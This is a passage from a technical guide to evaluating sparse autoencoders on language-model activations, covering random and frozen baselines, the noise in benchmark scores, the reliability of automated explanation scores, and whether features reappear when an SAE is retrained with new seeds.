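Matching the random weights to the covariance of the activations helped the frozen decoder but hurt the frozen encoder. The decoder in the table, whose random directions follow the covariance, explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% when the directions were spread evenly over the space. The encoder fell from 48% to 11% when its weights followed the covariance. An evaluator should therefore try random weights with and without this covariance and compare the SAE with the stronger baseline.

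### What the frozen baselines show about SAEs

These results show that high scores don't prove an SAE has learned its directions. They are weaker evidence that SAEs fail to learn them, partly because the soft-frozen decoder, the strongest baseline, is only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any particular true feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By chance, the closest direction in this dictionary would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a feature, if the directions are spread evenly. A soft-frozen direction can therefore learn a lot about a feature. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69,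 probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. The last two are still not far below the trained SAE's scores, so the objection weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

Some tests also don't use the decoder. Probing and explanation scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder so that each feature had another feature's direction. The score for probing with five features was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the explanation score stayed at 0.790, but a causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Good probing and explanation scores are therefore no evidence that a feature's direction is right.

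The frozen encoder is the better baseline for those two tests, and trained SAEs beat it more clearly. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had explanation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, whose threshold was set to keep the usual number of features active. It scored 0.744 on probing and 0.694 on explanation, compared with 0.858 and 0.790 for the trained SAE. Trained encoders do learn something, but random baselines score much higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One reason is that a probe picks its features from thousands, and some of them will match almost any label by chance.

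The causal editing score averages two parts, whether the edit changed the target fact and whether it left other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, with 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and its baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. We can learn little about the features from this comparison, because even the trained SAE barely did better than no edit. The comparison at layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, is much more informative.

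Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs, and the evidence fits that reading. An evaluator should report the gap between a feature's score and its baseline, because an SAE whose directions have barely moved from random ones can still get a raw explanation score of 0.87.

### SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network

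The remaining baseline changes the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-k SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. One kind of copy had new random values in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised the rest. A third used the model's weights from before training.

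One noise control gives the trained model a new random vector for each token, so a word never has the same input twice. This shows what scores the pipeline produces when the input has no consistent structure.

Automated explanations were scored for 100 features sampled from each SAE. The randomised copies scored close to the trained model, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and randomised scores were closest in the largest models, but in the 70-million-parameter model the randomised copies scored noticeably lower. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. Loss recovered wasn't informative, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

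A random network can score well because the text already has structure, and random weights largely preserve it. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The coefficients stay the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with such steps can make their activations even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

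The features themselves did differ. Many of those from random networks were active on a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to explain. To measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens, the researchers calculated its entropy, −Σ p log p, where *p* is the share of the feature's total activation that fell on each distinct token. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active on one token has entropy 0, and a feature spread evenly over eight tokens has entropy 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network and stayed generally lower in the randomised copies. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high explanation scores.

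Token entropy is useful here because it needs no labels or descriptions. But it doesn't measure quality, since the noise control had consistently high entropy and its features were meaningless. It works only for comparing a trained network with a randomised one, layer by layer, and alongside another test. Heap and colleagues' result shows that an average explanation score can't establish that SAEs find something extra in trained networks, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

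### How much the benchmark scores move by themselves

A baseline needs a margin of error. Chanin measured one for the quality scores in SAEBench, the public benchmark described earlier, using three tests.

The first was to repeat each score five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any change then comes from the scoring procedure, because the SAE is identical. From the standard deviation *s* of the five results, Chanin calculated the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence:

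smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

The factor √2 appears because both scores contain noise, and 2.78 is the cut-off for a standard deviation estimated from only five runs.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
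| Causal editing (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation, 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared explanation scores for the frozen baselines using a single run on 200 features. At that sample size, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010, which makes the smallest reliable difference about 0.04. The gap in explanation scores, 0.87 against 0.90, is smaller than that. The gap in probing scores, 0.69 against 0.72, is also smaller than the 0.035 in the table. The two studies used different SAEs, so the comparison is rough, but neither gap is clearly larger than the noise.

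Averaging over more runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, it is t × s × √(2/S), where *t* is the cut-off for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3 *s* for three runs and 1.5 *s* for five. (Chanin gives 1.6 *s* and 1.0 *s*, which don't follow from the formula.) Repeating a score on one SAE doesn't measure the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds, which may be larger than the differences between runs. Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds when probing with one feature, nearly three times the 0.009 in the table.

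Chanin's second test was whether a score can tell SAEs apart as they train. Chanin scored four SAEs of clearly different designs at intervals as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Two scores, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, got worse during training when 500 features were switched off. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this degrades a probe for that class more than probes for related classes. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on data where two attributes always occur together, then checks whether switching off features for the unwanted attribute removes the bias. The spurious correlation removal score also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting of 10 features.

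A score that falls during training is faulty only if training improves the features, and lower reconstruction error can't prove that it does. The more serious finding is that only seven of 34 scores convincingly separated four similar SAEs, each trained from three seeds, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For several scores, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. The scores' rankings of the SAEs broadly agreed when the designs were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but were nearly unrelated when the designs were similar (0.08).

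For the third test, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality is known. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. These are more realistic than independent random features, since some directions are common and others rare, and 10,880 of the 16,384 form 128 trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 directions, on this data, using five designs. Chanin then checked whether benchmark scores rose with the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true directions paired with them.

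Probing scores tracked the ground truth, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features the SAE was large enough to learn. But they saturated on the simplest tasks, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% with 16 features, even though the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting, and it did better on features that the SAE was too small to have learned. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at 10 features and −0.64 at 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on spurious correlation removal at the usual setting.

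Chanin recommends dropping targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. The strongest reason to do so is the perfect SAE's poor result. Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable score in the audit, but it depends on human labels. The synthetic test couldn't cover automated explanations or causal editing, because artificial directions have no meaning in language.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with known feature directions, and again found that the SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered the true directions poorly. With 20 active features, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the SAE was only 0.32. Top-k explained 90% of the variance, with an average similarity of 0.64. Evaluators can test a new extraction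 method on such data first, since a method that misses known directions gives little reason to trust the ones it finds in a real network.

### How much automated explanation scores depend on the pipeline

Chanin's noise figures for automated explanation describe an average over 1,000 features, and individual features are much less stable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score depends on choices in the pipeline. They used SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open model, and changed one choice at a time:

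- the body of text that the passages came from
- the random draw of activating passages
- the language model that wrote the explanations
- the wording of the explanations.

Each feature received four scores. For simulation, a model predicts the activation on each token from the feature's description. For detection, it identifies the passages that activate the feature, and for fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept.

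Reliability here is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance between runs for a single feature is 0.03, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The estimate can be slightly negative when there are no stable differences between features.

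When only the random draw of passages changed, the intraclass correlation (ICC) on Pythia-160M was −0.02 for simulation, −0.01 for purity, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. All four were also poor on Apertus-8B. Which features looked easy to explain therefore depended mostly on which passages the pipeline picked. Rewording the explanations mattered far less for most scores. On Pythia-160M, the ICC was 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, though only 0.24 for fuzzing.

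Low reliability is sometimes expected, since a feature for code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is an unlikely cause. An ICC can also be low because the features in a sample are all about equally easy to explain, so it is best read together with the spread of the scores.

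The pipeline choices together explained more of the variance than the SAE's design did, on every score and in both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone explained 59% and the design less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of text explained 50%.

This problem doesn't show up in averages. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 for all four bodies of text. But the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, which is 0.4 features on average for two random sets of ten from roughly 250. Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal it either, because they remained similar even when the scores changed a lot.

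This affects how to read Heap and colleagues, who relied mainly on fuzzing. Their main result compares averages over 100 features, which are steadier than individual scores, so it doesn't depend on how particular features rank. But their scores aren't reliable enough to show which single feature is most interpretable.

van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with new draws of passages and requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and a top-ten overlap of at least twice chance. The overlap threshold is very low. With 250 features, twice chance means sharing fewer than one feature in ten, so anyone who plans to study particular features should demand far more. Their experiments used one scoring model and one layer per network, so the exact shares of variance may not carry over to other set-ups.

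### A protocol for baselines and repeats

1. **Simulate the geometric null.** Use the dictionary's own size and the covariance of the activations. Report each matching score beside its null and on the rescaled 0-to-1 scale.
2. **Train the frozen baselines.** Give the frozen-decoder, soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs the same data, size and sparsity as the SAE under test. Add an untrained SAE with the same number of active features, which costs almost nothing. Compare the SAE with the strongest baseline on each score, and for scores that ignore the decoder, always include the frozen encoder.
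3. **Train an SAE on a randomised copy of the network.** Match the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and include the noise control. Compare explanation scores and token entropy at every layer tested.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Use at least three training seeds for the SAE and for every baseline, and five if the gap is small. Run each score five times on one fixed SAE to measure its own noise. For explanation scores, draw at least three fresh sets of passages. Treat pairs of seeds as dependent when calculating errors.
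5. **Report enough for someone else to judge the gap.** For every score, give the average, the baseline, the difference, the standard deviation over seeds and the smallest reliable difference. For explanation scores, add the text collection, the number of passages and how the pipeline chose them, the number of draws, the name and version of the explaining model, the ICC and the top-ten overlap. Leave out targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal.

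## Testing stability: does the feature come back when training is repeated?

A feature can outperform every baseline and still depend on the random weights its SAE started with. Training adjusts those weights in small steps until the loss stops falling, which can happen at many different solutions. Two runs that differ only in their starting weights may therefore reconstruct the activations equally well with different directions. An evaluator can't tell from a single SAE which features would have appeared with other starting weights, so they have to train another SAE from different weights and check which features reappear.

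### Matching features between runs

1. **Retrain.** Train the SAE several times with a new seed each time. Keep the activations, dictionary size, sparsity and training length the same, so that only the seed can explain a difference.
2. **Compare directions.** Scale every decoder direction to length one and calculate the cosine between each direction in one run and each direction in another. Features have no fixed order in an SAE, so the comparison has to cover every pair.
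3. **Match.** Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its closest direction in the other run, and several features may end up with the same one. One-to-one matching uses each direction only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.
4. **Set a threshold.** Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7.
5. **Score.** For each feature, count the runs in which it has a match. For the dictionary, report the share of features with a match or the average cosine.

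Suppose run A finds the directions a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1). Run B finds b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and b₃ = (0, 1, 0). The cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

With nearest-neighbour matching, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, and a₃ matches b₂. All three cosines are above 0.7, so every feature of run A seems to come back. One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once, so the best pairing is a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂. The cosine for a₂ is then 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold, so only two of the three features come back.

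The pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) turns this pairing into one score for the dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose it as a standard measure. For two dictionaries of *n* unit-length directions,

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × max Σ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

where π is a one-to-one pairing and the maximum runs over all such pairings. In the example, it is (0.96 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.79. The absolute value treats a direction and its opposite as the same. That suits methods whose coefficients can be negative, but SAE coefficients can't be, so for SAEs the signed cosine is safer.

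A score for a single feature needs more than two runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, define the reappearance probability as the chance that a new run contains a match for the feature. They choose one run as the anchor and estimate the probability for each of its features from N other runs:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a direction whose cosine with dᵢ is at least 0.7) / N

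A feature that has a match in 15 of 20 other runs scores 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.10. The estimate is very rough when there are few runs. For example, a feature that truly reappears half the time has a 25% chance of matching in both of two other runs, which would make it look perfectly stable. The average score over a dictionary estimates the share of its features that one more run would reproduce.

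Stability results depend on the cosine similarity required to count two features as a match. At a threshold of 0.7, directions about 45 degrees apart can match, so one feature can match two others that are at right angles to each other. Evaluators should therefore report results at several thresholds, along with the match rate expected by chance.

Researchers should also check that matched features are active on the same inputs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did this for Top-k SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The median correlation between the activity of matched features was 0.90, while a feature's correlation with its second-best match was at most 0.03. In that setting, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 picked out features that behave alike.

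### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched features once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with both cosines at 0.7 or more. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Matching features to their nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one made almost no difference, because most features had the same partner either way.

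Most of the missing features did not appear in additional runs either. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of matching in each other run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have gone unmatched. So features differ greatly in how often they recur, and some hardly ever do.

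Features without a match often looked interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Yet its cosine similarity with the feature it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and features shared by more runs scored higher on average. Still, a good explanation doesn't show that a feature would reappear after retraining, and any one run probably misses interpretable features that another would find.

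SAEs that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty shared more features across training runs than Top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This may partly explain why earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared, since those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or the number of active features, and it rose with longer training. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that its dictionary shouldn't be taken as a list of the features a model truly uses.

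### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to study individual features. Each SAE had 16,384 directions and 64 active features. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The 0.75 average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's shared fractions, but the two studies used different networks, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

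They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. To find out how much each group contributes, they set the coefficients of randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then put the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage on both measures.

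The experiment measures average effects on ordinary text. A feature that is active on one input in a million can't change such an average much, even if it determines the output on that input. The result supports ignoring unstable features when the aim is to account for most of the network's predictions, but it gives less reason to ignore them when searching for rare behaviour.

Unstable features are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces these features span in different training runs, meaning the sets of points reachable by adding up multiples of their directions. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another run's, so the subspace stayed much the same even though the individual features changed.

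In one artificial example, activations in 32 dimensions were built from 100 known directions, of which 80 were spread throughout the space and 20 lay in a single plane. Top-k SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. With 20 directions crowded into two dimensions, many sets of directions can approximate the same points, and the starting weights determine which set a run finds.

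In GPT-2, the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features effectively fill about 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain on average 65% of a direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed. An evaluator who repeats this test should compare the overlap with that of random subspaces of the same size. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

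### The case for consistency as a standard score

Song and colleagues argue that every paper on SAEs should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If features change with the seed, other researchers can't replicate findings about them and have to label features again for each new SAE. Researchers who use techniques such as removing a feature to suppress a behaviour also tend to assume that the feature is a definite thing in the network. Reporting agreement matters most when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check an explanation against the data.

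To check that agreement between runs says something about correctness, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations with known directions. They compared PW-MCC with the same score calculated against the true dictionary. The table gives three of their settings, all with Top-k SAEs and the correct number of active features:

| True directions | SAE directions | Match with the truth | Agreement between runs |
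|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about the same |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

When the SAE had the right number of directions, agreement between runs and similarity to the true directions rose together during training and ended close to each other. An oversized SAE learned several good versions of each true direction, and different runs kept different versions, so agreement understated how good the features were. The undersized SAE scored lower on both measures, and even those scores overstate how well it did. The activations had only 20 dimensions, so by a rough calculation random directions would score about 0.65 against the truth and 0.5 against each other. Real networks probably have more features than an SAE has directions, so they most resemble the undersized case, where the evidence for using agreement as a measure of quality is weakest.

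On Pythia-160M, Top-k SAEs with 16,384 directions reached a PW-MCC of 0.80, which Song and colleagues offer as proof that high consistency is achievable. They tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 describes a tuned SAE rather than a typical one. They also asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations of matched features were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

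Their ranking of SAE types contradicts Paulo and Belrose's by placing Top-k above ReLU. One possible reason is that PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and the ReLU SAEs had many almost inactive features that matched badly and lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how many such features each recipe produces. It is best to report the score for all features and for the active ones alone, and to compare SAE types at similar sparsity and reconstruction error.

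Song and colleagues discuss the objection that a decomposition can be useful even if it isn't the only one possible. They reply that stability makes a decomposition more useful to science, and that claims about causes or safety require it, though exploratory work doesn't. How much stability is needed does depend on the claim. For example, an intervention can establish that a particular direction makes a model refuse requests, whether or not another SAE contains the same direction. Much more evidence is needed to claim that this direction is one of the network's own units, and a direction that disappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed is a poor candidate.

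### Changing more than the seed

Most seed experiments hold the data and their order fixed. This isolates the effect of the starting weights but also makes agreement between runs more likely, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. A user who wants to know whether a finding will hold up elsewhere should vary other conditions too.

The training text is the most obvious thing to vary between runs. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M activations from two text mixtures, the Pile and Dolma. The average cosine similarity between matched features was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower when the two SAEs were trained on different mixtures than when they were trained on the same one. Both mixtures are broad samples of English text, so the gap could well be wider between, say, web pages and computer code.

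Dictionary size often has a large effect on stability. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an average of 93.3% of features matched between pairs of runs with different seeds when the SAE had only 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 directions to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had twice as many active features. But a larger dictionary doesn't always reduce stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 directions, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Because the effect varies this much, the evaluator has to measure it for each network and layer.

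A related check is whether a feature reappears when the dictionary size changes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 59% of the directions in a 512-direction SAE had a match in every larger dictionary tested. Such features depend less on the dictionary size, which the researcher chose for convenience.

The number of active features, *k*, can matter even more. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 directions on a billion tokens and found that 64% of features were stable across three seeds at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, nearly 80% of the features were inactive or almost inactive, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Longer training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

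### The confound with activation frequency

Features that are active more often tend to be more stable. In Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched features that were active on fewer than about 2 tokens in a million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than about 27,000. The training loss sums errors over tokens, so a feature that reduces error on many tokens lowers the loss more, and each run is more likely to learn it.

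Stability may appear to be a sign of quality only because it is related to how often a feature is active. Frequent features may also be easier to explain or have larger effects, in which case stability would predict these properties without adding any information beyond frequency. Comparing stable and unstable features that are active equally often controls for this.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran into this problem with Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They wanted to use stability to decide which features were worth the cost of examining with a language model. They gave the language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick the one that didn't. A feature passed if the language model was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

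The researchers first compared the most and least stable features, matched on activation frequency, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups among the frequently active features, almost none of which can pass the test. They then sampled 141 less frequent features and measured each one's stability as its average cosine with its matches in two other runs. Of the 17 features with a stability of at least 0.5, 9 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. Stability was therefore informative in this frequency range, but the researchers acknowledge that they chose the range after seeing where stability helped. A separate analysis with labelled concepts showed no benefit from stability among the most frequent fifth of features.

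A simpler measure did better. For each feature, they calculated the share of its active positions that held its most common amino acid (amino acids are the building blocks of proteins). Ranking features by this share identified passing features with an average precision of 0.77, against 0.40 for ranking by stability, and needed only one SAE. But the language model's answers mostly reflected which amino acids it was shown, which favours this measure, so the comparison is weaker evidence about which measure finds better features.

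The stability filter also discarded some of the most interesting features. Five of the features that passed marked functional sites in proteins, but only one of these was stable. One of the discarded features was active on 9 of the 23 examples of a motif found in enzymes called kinases. It responded only to the amino acid histidine, and about half of the histidines that activated it were in this motif, 114 times the share among all histidines. Jedryszek and Crook found no evidence of the shared subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues' account would suggest, although they had only five features to test. As the histidine feature shows, an unstable feature can track something real, and a stability filter will tend to lose features that are active only in narrow contexts.

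Activation frequency doesn't fully explain stability, however. Among features that mostly responded to one amino acid, the stable ones covered most of its occurrences, even after the researchers adjusted for activation frequency. Lim and colleagues used a classifier to predict stability from a single run and measured how often it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one, which guessing would do half the time (0.5). Activation frequency alone scored 0.61. Neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and the ten closest directions in its own dictionary, scored 0.82, and six statistics together scored 0.87.

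Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable, although they had expected the reverse because a crowded region leaves more room for alternatives. To rule out an effect of geometry alone, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its internal arrangement but destroys any real correspondence with the first. Crowding then no longer predicted stability. The classifier can serve as a first screen that takes little compute, but they left out features that matched in only some of the other runs, which are the hardest to classify. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens also did much worse, at about 0.70, on SAEs trained on a billion.

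### Training methods that raise stability

The first option is to use a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 directions. The table pairs each alternative with the Top-k SAE closest to it in explained variance. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
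|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| Top-k | 48 | 0.882 | 56% | 8.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which ReLU SAEs are more stable than Top-k SAEs but reconstruct worse at the same sparsity. To reconstruct about as well, ReLU SAEs need more active features per token.

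An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from all its active features together. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs must also reconstruct it as well as they can from only the first feature in their list, the first two, the first three and so on. This moves the most useful features to the front and leaves fewer equally good arrangements. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the features near the front were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which order features only in groups, but the later features and the dictionary as a whole were less stable. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly worse, so the researchers compared versions with similar losses. The method is better suited to finding a few hundred reliable features than thousands.

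Weight penalties can raise the percentage of stable features partly by reducing the number of active ones. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the sum of the squared weights to the loss of Top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among active features, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule in three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty permanently switched off about 90% of the dictionary. With k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a far smaller gain than the percentages imply. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much the same effect, but they didn't test this.

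Another approach is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They used these to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about two million tokens. It came close to an ordinary SAE on explained variance, probing with one feature (0.67 against 0.66), and automated explanation (0.85 against 0.82). Four runs were enough to get mostly stable features. The method requires several times as much training as a single SAE.

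The high stability is partly due to the researchers selecting features that had reappeared. Some features became less stable during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction. A stricter test would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs and measure how well they match.

Some methods aim to make the overall structure of the dictionary reproducible. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes ConSDL, a sparse-coding method tested on the image model CLIP. The researchers grouped similar directions into clusters and checked whether other runs gave clusters of the same sizes in the same places. ConSDL's clusters recurred more consistently than the SAEs' clusters. Comparing clusters is useful when individual features change between runs but the regions they cover remain stable.

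### Stable features that are still artefacts

A method that makes the same mistake in every run will produce stable but wrong features. Suppose a network has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) that are usually active together, and a researcher trains an SAE that allows only one active feature per input (*k* = 1). The best single direction for most inputs is (0.71, 0.71), so every run will learn it. This merged feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each true direction, just enough to count as a match for both. Song and colleagues found in artificial data that setting *k* too low led SAEs to merge true features or ignore some of them. They treat high agreement between runs combined with poor reconstruction as a warning sign.

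Features can also agree across runs because the runs share starting weights. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on different text but from the same seed, the average cosine between matched features was 0.8, much higher than with different seeds. The later features had hardly moved from their starting values, so they matched because they started out identical. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its published Gemma Scope collection also started from the same seed. They warn that another group's success in matching features across layers of the Gemma 2 models probably depends on the shared seed.

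Features can also be stable because of structure in the input, even if the network has learned nothing. In the Boltz-1 study, the most reproducible features detected single amino acids, which every run can recover because they are already in the input. Jedryszek and Crook note that SAEs find such features even in a protein model with shuffled weights. A randomised copy of the network is therefore a useful control here too. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, hardly any features were stable, although some still received high explanation scores. For that network, stability therefore distinguished learned structure from structure in the input when automated explanation failed to.

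Changing the seed won't reveal that a feature comes from repeated text. If the training data contain the same legal notice thousands of times, every run is likely to learn a direction for it. The evaluator can train a second set of SAEs on a different collection of text, or remove the duplicates and train again. If the direction disappears, it reflected that sample of text, although the network may still respond to the notice.

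## Testing uniqueness: do other decompositions fit equally well?

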